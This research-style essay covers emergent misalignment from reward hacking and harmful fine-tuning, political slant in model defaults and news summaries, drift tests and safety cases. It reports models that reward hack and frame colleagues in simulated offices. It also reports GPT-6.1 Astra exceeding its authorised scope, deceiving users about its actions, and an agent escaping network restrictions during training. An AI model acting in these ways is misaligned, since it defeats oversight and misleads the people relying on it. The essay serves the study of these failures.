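Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the misalignment with open models and found it less consistently. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), most of their models learned to reward hack, but the amount of wider misbehaviour varied. One small Olmo model gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions only 2.5% of the time, yet it framed a colleague in 65% of trials in a simulated office. The highest rate in that scenario, 71%, came from two training methods that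 the researchers had combined by mistake.

The gap between chat and agentic behaviour that Golechha and colleagues found existed before any repair, because they did not test whether chat training would repair their models. A model can pass a chat test and fail an agentic one simply because the agentic scenario brings out misbehaviour better. MacDiarmid and colleagues have better evidence of incomplete repair, since they compared results on the same tests before and after safety training.

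### Features of a misaligned character

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. Out of about 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after harmful fine-tuning. They then steered the model along each of these directions to see which affected its behaviour.

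The feature with the strongest effect responded most to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misbehaviour. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. The researchers apply the persona selection account to harmful training. On this account, fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies the characters likely to give them, and the misbehaviour spreads because those characters also behave badly in many other ways.

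In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering along one of them induced misalignment in up to 62% of answers. When they searched a large collection of web pages for text related to these features, they found stories about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on text about villains therefore seems to have much less effect than training on answers in a villain's style.

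In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations from before the harmful fine-tuning to predict which questions it would later give misaligned answers to. So how broadly a value change spreads may depend partly on which questions the model already treated as similar.

Measuring persona features can reveal changes that standard tests miss. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad data with good, the toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, although the misalignment score was zero. The score rose only when bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on only 5% insecure code misbehaved when given a cue. The feature's increased activity may therefore have been an early sign of conditional misalignment, but confirming this would require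 measuring the feature and the cued behaviour in the same models.

Activations also help to explain which cues work. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained inoculated versions of a small Qwen model on five kinds of bad advice. These gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% of the time under the training prompt, which described the assistant as evil. For each of a range of other prompts t, the researchers calculated

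similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) stands for the activations just before the model replies to question q under prompt t, and μ is the average of the activations over the inoculated training examples. The cosine is 1 when h(q, t) and μ point in the same direction.

The more similar a prompt's activations were to those from training, the more misbehaviour it brought back (rank correlation 0.89). Similarity in the meaning of the text was a weaker predictor (0.67). For models that had learned to write in capital letters, similarity of activations predicted the behaviour very well, while similarity of text did not predict it at all. This could explain why a prompt with a harmless or opposite meaning can act as a cue, since the fine-tuned model may process it much as it processed the training prompt. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only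 correlational. They also chose the layer where activations predicted best, which may somewhat exaggerate the advantage of activations over text.

### What reduced the cued behaviour

Inoculation prompting worked better when the training answers came from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues used a prompt instructing the model to answer trivia questions wrongly and all other questions honestly. They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers GPT-4.1 had written under this prompt, and another on answers written by a Qwen model. When tested with the same prompt, the first copy gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time and the second 21.6%. Obedience to the prompt cannot explain these misaligned answers, because it called for honesty on such questions. Prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning had no effect on the copy trained on GPT-4.1's answers.

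Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In both models, however, conditional misalignment increased as the training answers became less probable under the original model. One would expect this if inoculation works by reducing how much the model has to change.

Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. Under the restored prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers produced without reasoning. The rate was 3.1% when the training included the other model's reasoning, in which that model often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the empty markers around it, the rate was 6.3%, so about four-fifths of the improvement did not depend on the reasoning text. The researchers also turned reasoning off during the test, which may have weakened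 the cue by making the test less like the training.

These two findings may explain why inoculation prompting worked well at Anthropic, where models learn from their own attempts and reason in writing. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that it reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. They tested their models without the inoculation prompt, so those figures do not show how the models would behave if a similar prompt appeared later. Independent evidence is mixed. Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit but note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable improvement in the models they tested.

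### One set of values or several

On the dispositional view, a model that behaves well until it meets a cue has a single conditional disposition, just like a model that answers one way by default and another on request. This description is useful because it requires anyone making a claim about the model to specify the context. For example, the diluted GPT-4o is aligned on ordinary questions, but about a fifth of its answers are misaligned when it has to format them like code.

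But it is strange to count such a condition as part of a model's values. Ordinary values have conditions too, but those conditions are reasons to choose differently, as when honesty gives way because a lie would save a life. The format of an answer is not a reason to recommend a crime, and an instruction never to adopt a persona is not a reason to adopt it. Such cues seem to affect which considerations guide the answer without being considerations themselves.

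The diluted GPT-4o still gives acceptable answers more than three-quarters of the time with the cue present, so if the cue switches the model between two sets of values, the switch is far from complete. Two findings do support the idea of two sets of values. The cued behaviour includes harmful advice, deception and extreme opinions rather than a single bad habit, and the toxic persona feature looks like part of a second character.

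*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may also make a model worse at keeping its characters apart. The researchers asked models to play various personas. Across these personas, the activations of a version trained on insecure code varied in fewer independent directions than those of the original model or of a control trained on secure code. If a model's characters have partly merged, its misbehaviour might come from losing the distinctions between villainous and helpful characters rather than from a second set of values.

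Longer conversations could help to distinguish a model that sometimes adopts a malicious character from one with a single character that sometimes misbehaves. Suppose a cue produces misaligned answers 22% of the time. If the model adopts a malicious character in 22% of conversations and a helpful one in the rest, a conversation that starts with a misaligned answer should usually continue with more of them. If it has a single character that misbehaves in 22% of its answers, the second answer should be misaligned about 22% of the time, whatever the first was like. But a model's earlier answers influence its later ones in any case, so a tester would also need to insert the same misaligned first answer into conversations with the original model and measure how often it also gives misaligned answers afterward.

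## What users who want a model free of provider values need

The misbehaviour in those experiments came from harmful training data. Customers who want a model free of its provider's values usually worry about something more ordinary, such as a political leaning in routine work. They may want any of three things. The first is answers without the provider's slant on contested subjects. The second is the absence of that slant in choices the customer didn't specify, such as what a summary leaves out or how an agent settles a trade-off. The third is assurance that the provider cannot change the model later.

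Suppose a Republican state party's research office uses a hosted model with a system prompt that sets out the party's platform. Staff ask it for the best case for a lower corporate tax, and they want an argument that party members would recognise. Every morning the model also chooses twenty articles from several hundred and condenses them into a press briefing, although nobody has told it which outlets to trust or which quotations to keep. The office tested the model in spring and wants it to behave the same way in the last week of the autumn campaign.

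Write s_P for the provider's standing instructions and s_O for the office's. The model's answers then follow the distribution

p_θ(y | s_P, s_O, x)

For the tax argument, an output change is enough, because the office only needs s_O to produce the right answers on the subjects it covers. The briefing involves choices that s_O doesn't cover, so it requires a disposition change, at least in the deployed system. The campaign depends on θ and s_P staying the same, and the office controls neither. Hosted fine-tuning would not give the office control, because the provider would still hold the retrained weights.

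### Why an output change may be enough

Many customers need only something like the tax argument. They can list the subjects that matter, write a prompt that covers them and check the answers. A fixed prompt yields a stable system as long as the weights and the provider's instructions stay the same. Experiments with political personas show that a detailed prompt can greatly change commercial models' answers.

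Users also judge a model by its outputs. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt led many models to take a more neutral position, which more users trusted.

Anthropic lets customers who use Claude through its API configure it to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy, according to a footnote in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The office could therefore get its tax argument from a closed model.

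The briefing is harder, because no prompt can list every choice involved in condensing twenty articles. The model's defaults determine the choices that the office's instructions don't cover.

### Slant in choices nobody specified

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 ordinary tasks to six models and to 100 people in the United States. The tasks did not mention values, but each could reveal one. Three-quarters of the people paid 11% more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, while most models rarely did. When working out a restaurant bill with a tip, GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10%, while Gemini and the people tipped nearly 20% on average.

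All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 tasks, and the models differed significantly from one another on 27. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may choose differently. But the disagreement between models is good evidence that the tasks allowed more than one answer and that each model's answer came from its training.

News summaries provide more direct evidence about politics. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected summaries of 13,777 American news articles from three web browsers with built-in AI for *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. The summaries removed far more slant than they added, and 94.7% of ideologically neutral articles received neutral summaries. But the browsers did not tone down all partisan articles equally. The table gives the share of articles whose summary took a more neutral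 stance towards the party.

| Browser | Pro-Democratic | Anti-Democratic | Pro-Republican | Anti-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 37% | 37% | 53% | 24% |
| Chrome | 38% | 33% | 40% | 24% |
| Comet | 30% | 30% | 31% | 20% |

Suppose the office read 100 articles favourable to Republicans and 100 hostile to them. At the average rates for the three browsers, about 59 summaries would be as favourable as their articles and about 77 would be as hostile. The briefing would lean against the party even if no summary was more hostile than its source.

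Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express the two stances differently. If they tend to praise with adjectives and criticize by reporting events, for instance, almost any summary would lose more of the praise. The audit also can't separate the effect of the models' weights from the effect of the browsers' own instructions.

Other studies give conflicting results on which way summaries lean. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, asked 13 open-weight models to combine articles about the same event from left, centre and right outlets. With no political instruction, the models over-represented partisan content and under-represented the centre. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found that nine models tended towards centrist framing, even in summaries meant to lean left or right. Both studies relied on automated judges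 of political leaning, whose errors could skew the results in either direction. The office would have to measure its own briefings to find out which way they lean.

A summary can also be slanted without containing an error. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a benchmark applied to 27 summarisation models, includes summaries that fit the facts but emphasise a more evaluative reading of the event. Standard measures of summary quality largely miss this kind of slant.

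The model has to choose articles before it can summarise them. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of stories that had the same content but were attributed to different outlets, asking which had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets. With real articles from AllSides, a site that collects left, centre and right coverage, the models' choices depended more on the outlet than on the content. Accounting for these outlet preferences substantially changed the conclusions about the models' political bias. A model might pick left-leaning articles because it rates their outlets highly rather than because it favours their politics, but the office would get the same briefing in either case.

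Models with strong preferences also ranked the outlets in similar orders, possibly because they learned from much of the same web text. If so, the slant is not specific to any one provider, and switching providers would not remove it. The office also could not reliably discover the slant by asking the models, because how closely their stated rankings matched their actual choices varied widely.

### How far instructions reach

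A prompt can influence tasks it does not mention, as Slocum and colleagues found with false facts, so the office might hope that a good description of its priorities would also influence the briefing.

The evidence from comparable tasks is discouraging. Khan and colleagues found that instructions to disregard a story's source largely failed. Huang and colleagues tried four prompts intended to reduce bias in summaries. The prompts improved or worsened the summaries' overall political balance, depending on the model, but hardly affected how closely the sentiment towards people and organisations matched the original articles. The summaries also mentioned fewer of those people and organisations. An office that asked for balance could get equal space for both parties but a colder description of its candidate than in the sources. Both studies used mainly small or medium-sized models, and stronger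 ones may follow such instructions better.

Agents can also fail to act on values they mention. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) examines agents that operate software through its ordinary screens and buttons. Without instructions about values, the agents favoured cheap and highly rated options. When told to value tradition or sustainability, they named the value in their reasoning and identified options that fitted it, but tended to choose the convenient ones in the end. A tester who read only the reasoning would overestimate the instruction's effect.

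Even an instruction about style can change how a model handles values. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With neutral information in memory, assistants almost always explained the trade-off, and at most 3% of answers simply picked an option, which meant deciding by someone else's priorities. When the memory contained a preference for short answers, that share rose to 38% for Gemini and 33% for DeepSeek but stayed at 3% for another model, Luna.

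No model can make such choices without some set of priorities, because a briefing of twenty articles has to leave out hundreds. A more realistic aim is steerable pluralism, in which a model can adopt any of a wide range of value systems on request and apply it faithfully. This also suits the office better than neutrality, because the office wants the party's priorities to decide which articles matter. A test of steerable pluralism should therefore cover the briefing as well as the tax argument. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluations should describe the distribution of values a system expresses in use instead of reducing it to a single verdict. Such a description would help the office identify the defaults it needs to override.

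The provider still limits which value systems a customer can choose. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which models follow the developer's core rules first, then the instructions of the business deploying them, then those of the user.

### What official rules and company tests measure

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows US federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle prohibits developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This prohibition concerns outputs and developers' intentions, although the principle's call for "neutral, nonpartisan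 tools" sounds like a requirement about dispositions.

If a model learned from web text to prefer certain outlets, that preference would not seem to breach that prohibition, because nobody intended it. Vendors can meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The order itself contains no test of outputs or dispositions.

The Office of Management and Budget's follow-up guidance in December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), comes closer to one. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a model card, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask about training, system prompts and the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The Department of Energy (2026) repeated the contract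 requirements in its purchasing guidance in May.

Most of this evidence concerns outputs. Vendors' answers about training could reveal something about a model's dispositions, but agencies don't have to ask for them, and the answers would be descriptions rather than measurements. The controls an agency may ask about under the guidance also include customisable system instructions, which add to the vendor's instructions without replacing them. Agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features, though these would only inform an agency of a change, not prevent it.

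OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several deserve attention
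- refusing without good reason

By this measure, the GPT-5 models were about 30% less biased than their predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

The varied wording makes this a mild test of robustness, but it still measures outputs under default conditions. OpenAI also excluded web search because it uses separate systems to find and select sources. The office's briefing depends on that kind of selection.

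OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on non-political subjects, such as cooking and computer code. If one response in 200 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

Anthropic's evaluation uses 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same kind of work from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two responses are equally helpful and detailed. Comparing responses avoids the need to define a neutral answer to each question. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.5 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

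These tests also measure outputs, and each covers a single response to a short request. Anthropic ran its models with the system prompt from its own app, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. It also trains even-handedness into Claude's character, and the published scores don't separate the effect of this training from that of the prompt. An office that replaced the app's prompt with its own would be using a different system from the one Anthropic tested. Running the same pairs with and without the prompt would show how much of the even-handedness came from the weights.

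The choice of grader also affects the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5 and the other grader differed most on Llama 4.

### Watching for silent changes

A good result applies only to the version tested, and providers can change a system prompt in minutes. Neumann and colleagues document edits to the instructions for xAI's "Ask Grok" feature during one week in July 2025. On 9 July, xAI removed a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It added a similar line on 12 July. On 15 July, it told the model to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of xAI or Elon Musk.

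These edits are public, but most providers keep their prompts confidential. Since the provider's instructions outrank the customer's, a new provider prompt could change the office's briefings even if the office's own prompt stayed the same.

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test that customers can use without access to the weights or the provider's prompt. While it was satisfied with the model, the office would write open-ended questions about a sensitive subject and collect several answers to each. Later, it would ask the same questions again. A separate program would turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The office would then average the old and new lists separately and calculate the cosine between the two averages, which is lower when the answers differ more.

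Some difference will arise by chance, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. To allow for this, the office mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates the cosine. It repeats this many times and calculates

p = (number of shuffles with a cosine as low as the real one) / (total number of shuffles)

If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a cosine that low, p is 0.003, and chance is a poor explanation.

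Kröger and Barkett simulated provider changes by adding a religious belief or a conspiracy theory to a neutral system prompt. They told the models given conspiracy theories not to mention them, and asked only general political questions. Across three models, the test detected 222 of 231 religious changes and 185 of 186 conspiracy changes. It gave a false alarm in 5 of 183 comparisons where the prompt stayed the same. In another experiment, based on Grok 4's real system prompt, it detected all 37 changes and gave no false alarms in 13 comparisons.

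Regular monitoring would produce more false alarms. If the office tested an unchanged model every week for a year and treated any p below 0.05 as a warning, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A threshold of 0.001 would reduce this to about 5%, but the test would miss more small changes.

The test detects any kind of difference, so an update that only made answers shorter could trigger a warning, and someone would have to read the answers to see whether their political slant had changed. Kröger and Barkett changed only prompts, so their results don't show how well the test would detect a light fine-tune or a switch to a compressed copy. The office would also need to include sample briefings, because a change in how the model summarises news may not affect its answers to general questions.

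### What open weights provide

If the office downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, it controls θ, and no provider can insert hidden instructions. The office can record a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if any weight did, and confirm in autumn that the file is the same one it tested in spring. It can also probe the activations or retrain the model. It has to keep the rest of the system fixed too, because a compressed copy of R1 1776 refused questions that the uncompressed copy answered.

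Having a model's weights doesn't change what the model learned. All of Huang and colleagues' models and most of Khan and colleagues' had open weights, and they still had slanted defaults. Retraining can also add preferences that nobody chose. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same version of Llama, one with Meta's own later training and the other trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The two models differed markedly in which sources they preferred. The US guidance doesn't apply its requirements to models that agencies acquire under free open-source licences, but it still advises agencies to check those models against the neutrality principle before use.

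A model fixed at one version also doesn't get its maker's later corrections. If a newer version is more even-handed, the office has to choose between keeping a model whose slant it has already measured and switching to one whose defaults it would have to test again.

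## What safety arguments about steerable models need

A party office that rents a hosted model cannot change the weights or overrule the provider's instructions. Providers can present the same arrangement as a safety feature, with an argument that has three premises:

1. Customers can adjust how the model handles contested values, such as how it weighs equality against growth.
2. The model's protective limits, such as refusing to help build weapons or staying within the task a user authorised, hold whatever adjustments customers make.
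3. Those limits cover the harms that matter, and customers cannot train them away.

If all three premises are true, one closed model can safely serve people with many different outlooks.

Providers' published rules limit what an operator (the business that deploys the model) can change. In Neumann and colleagues' hierarchy, the developer's core rules take priority over the operator's instructions, and Anthropic's usage policy restricts the values an operator can give Claude. An operator may therefore ask for a partisan tone but is not allowed to switch off a core rule. Only testing can show whether the model follows these priorities when instructions conflict.

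The provider can still move the limits. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model so that it can be made to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. "Fixed" can therefore only mean that customers cannot loosen the limits. Since the weights contain a way to tighten refusals, the provider has to show that nothing a customer types will loosen them.

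The first two premises need different evidence. Write S for all the instructions customers may give, and H for the answers that the limits should prevent. The premises then become:

- for each outlook, at least one s in S makes the model's answers express it
- for every s in S and every question x, the probability that the answer falls in H is at most some tiny number ε

Output evidence is enough to show that a prompt can steer a model toward particular views. A tester writes a libertarian prompt and checks the answers, much as Bućan and colleagues did with their twelve personas. The claim that no prompt will make the model regularly give harmful answers is about a disposition, because it covers prompts and questions that nobody has written yet. A list of safe answers can't prove this claim, though a single counterexample would refute it.

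The third premise is partly a judgment about which harms matter and partly a claim about access. Keeping the weights closed does not guarantee that the claim about access is true if the provider sells fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-4o on poisonous fish recipes through OpenAI's API. Where customers can do that, the limits have to hold in every set of weights they can create through the service.

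### The dilemma

An opponent can attack the argument with a dilemma. Suppose a customer steers a model towards a libertarian outlook. If the steering changes only the model's outputs, the provider's values still guide every choice the prompt leaves open. If it changes the model's dispositions, the steering that altered its judgments about taxation may also have altered its unwillingness to help build a weapon.

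| | Output change | Disposition change |
|---|---|---|
| Contested values | The model argues for the customer's outlook on request, but its defaults still decide what a briefing leaves out | The customer's outlook also guides choices that no instruction mentions |
| Protective limits | One prompt obtains a harmful answer, and the model refuses without it | The model gives harmful help in many contexts |

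The provider wants to change the model's contested values (top row) without changing its limits (bottom row). The opponent replies that changing only the model's outputs on contested values doesn't give the customer enough, and that changing its dispositions on them puts the limits at risk.

The complaint that a steered model keeps its provider's values underneath is about how well the model serves customers, not how safe it is. It weakens the first premise for customers who need more than answers on listed subjects, but it doesn't affect the second. A safety argument even depends on the model keeping the provider's protective values.

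However, what lies underneath may not be the provider's values. Marks and colleagues contrast two views of how a language model relates to the Assistant character it voices. In one, illustrated with a masked monster, the underlying model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. In the other, the model resembles an operating system that runs whatever character the text calls for and has no aims. Testing the Assistant's character is a good way to test the limits if the operating-system view is right, but if the monster view is right, the Assistant could pass every such test and the system could still act against its limits.

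The other half of the dilemma claims only that a change *may* affect the protective limits. If contested values and protective limits can change independently, a customer can have a model's outlook thoroughly changed while its limits stay intact, and the dilemma fails.

A retention ratio is a poor test of whether a model's opinions changed separately from its protective limits. Suppose a fine-tune raises agreement with a tax policy by 40 percentage points and also raises the rate of harmful help from 0.01% to 0.05%. The ratio is 0.04/40, or 0.001, which looks like almost perfect separation. But harmful answers are now five times as common, and a million dangerous requests would produce 500 of them instead of 100. A tester therefore has to report the failure rate itself for protective limits.

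### Can contested values move without the limits?

Maiya and colleagues describe a refusal that survived several changes of character, which suggests that a model's safety behavior can persist when its other traits change. However, a single example doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing fewer harmless ones, so helpfulness and caution can improve together, at least in the company's own tests. Neither result involved political values.

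Inoculation prompting suggests how a trainer might keep a change narrow. On Marks and colleagues' account, it works by changing what the training examples imply about the Assistant. By the same reasoning, a company that wants a conservative model could train it on answers that a conscientious conservative would write, so that nothing in the examples implies a disregard for other people's safety. However, a change that looks narrow may still include conditional misalignment, which appears only in response to certain cues.

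Evidence against separability also comes from what training examples imply about the speaker. Emergent misalignment shows that harmful training in one field can affect behavior in many others, but harmless data can also have broad effects. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the training seems to have shifted the model's whole character to that period. Fine-tuning on political writings from that time could similarly teach the model the period's views about whom the law should protect, even if the trainer wanted to teach only its economics.

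A prompt may weaken a model's limits while it is present, but they return in the next conversation without it. Training is more dangerous in this respect because it can weaken the limits for everyone who uses the new weights.

The experiments with political personas do not settle the question, because they used questionnaires and news reports instead of dangerous requests. A direct test would give a model the same few thousand harmful requests with each political persona, with a neutral persona of equal length, and with no persona. It would then repeat the comparison after fine-tuning the model on each political outlook.

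Activations could provide a second test. Zare cites research that found approximately linear representations of refusal that researchers can manipulate. If r is a direction for refusal and v a direction for political slant, steering by αv shifts the activations along r by

α(v · r) / ‖r‖

The shift is zero if the two directions are perpendicular. That would be encouraging but not conclusive, because steering along the political direction could still change refusals through its effect on later layers.

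On current evidence, separability depends on the intervention, so a provider has to measure it for each steering method it offers. A good result for system prompts does not transfer to hosted fine-tuning.

### Clean test runs and rare failures

A customer and a safety assessor can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same results. If one briefing in 100 is slanted, the party office can correct it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Nobody can undo harm on that scale, so a safety claim has to cover rare failures that a customer might never encounter.

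The calculation for R1 1776's 1,000 uncensored answers extends to any number n of clean, independent runs. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures per million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
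| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 56 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The third row corresponds roughly to a real test. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Even if the test had found no failures, the true rate could still have been dozens per million tasks. Astra did receive flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour, about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence of improvement, but the remaining rate may still be unacceptable.

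Showing that a model fails at most once in a billion runs would take about 3 billion runs without a failure. A requirement that strict can be reasonable. At that rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day would still fail about once every 1,000 days, and few people would accept that if each failure caused severe harm.

The bound also applies only to the contexts that the tester sampled. Let c be the share of real use that contains some cue, p₀ the failure rate without the cue and p₁ the rate with it. The overall rate is

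p = (1 − c)p₀ + c·p₁

Suppose the cue appears in one conversation in 10,000 and causes failure 22.3% of the time, the rate that Dubiński and colleagues measured in a GPT-4o model trained on data that was one-fifth insecure code. The cue alone would cause about 22 failures per million conversations. A tester who sampled 3,000 real conversations would have a 74% chance of never seeing the cue. If the tester instead wrote standard questions without the cue, they would be estimating p₀ and would learn nothing about p₁, however many questions they ran.

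Adding another standard test may not help. Dubiński and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on poisonous fish recipes, and it matched the original on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Broadly misaligned models in the earlier study, by contrast, had lost accuracy on it. The cues were artificial, but Dubiński and colleagues also cite work by Murray and colleagues, who traced unintended behaviour in frontier models to differences in the format and style of their training data.

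OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

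Attackers make the sampling problem worse because they search for inputs that fail. If each attempt had a 1 in 18,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent automated attempts would have about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore have to search for failures too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model respects warnings, leaves planted bait alone during difficult hacking problems and admits that a search tool is broken. It also includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. Such searches can find failures that random sampling would miss, but they don't give a bound, because nobody knows what share of the possible failures they cover.

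### Safety cases and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends borrowing the safety case from aviation and nuclear power, industries that have long had to argue about failures too rare to count. It defines a safety case as a report that makes an organised argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also limits the claim to a given context. For a steerable model, the context includes every system prompt an operator may write, so a safety case based on the default assistant would cover only one of the configurations being sold.

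On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for documenting the safety of reinforcement learning and described safety cases as an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should clean their training data so that models earn no reward for exploiting flaws, attack their own sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. Because a model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested, developers should also track this and set thresholds that block further progress.

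These guidelines leave out internal and external deployment. They could help show that a model had sound dispositions when it left training, but not that its limits survive whatever operators add later. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list of known risks, like a list of test questions, may omit an important one.

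OpenAI's later account makes the gap more important. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to customers. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes without live internet access because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". As access broadens, it relies more on alignment and system-level controls. The safety argument therefore depends more on the model's dispositions at the stage when customers begin to steer it.

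OpenAI had by then withheld a model because of its behaviour in tests. On 28 September it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. The model sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that a different model caused the incident of 20 September, in which an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

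Repeated failures in tests are enough to reject a claim that the limits hold, so OpenAI did not need millions of runs to reach this decision. The failures also affected the provider's first two premises. Customers steer an agent partly by telling it what it may access or change, so a model that exceeds its authorised scope is less steerable as well as less safe. If the model also misreports its actions, both faults are harder to discover.

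The decision also bears on separability. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. Training the model to persist through obstacles may also have taught it to exceed limits. However, both traits concern when to stop, so they are more likely to change together than a view on taxation and a refusal to help with weapons. OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. Its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and also stayed within scope better, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

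Someone also has to decide how small ε should be. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its caution but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The objection would stand even if OpenAI's tests were perfect, because estimating a risk doesn't settle who may accept it on other people's behalf.

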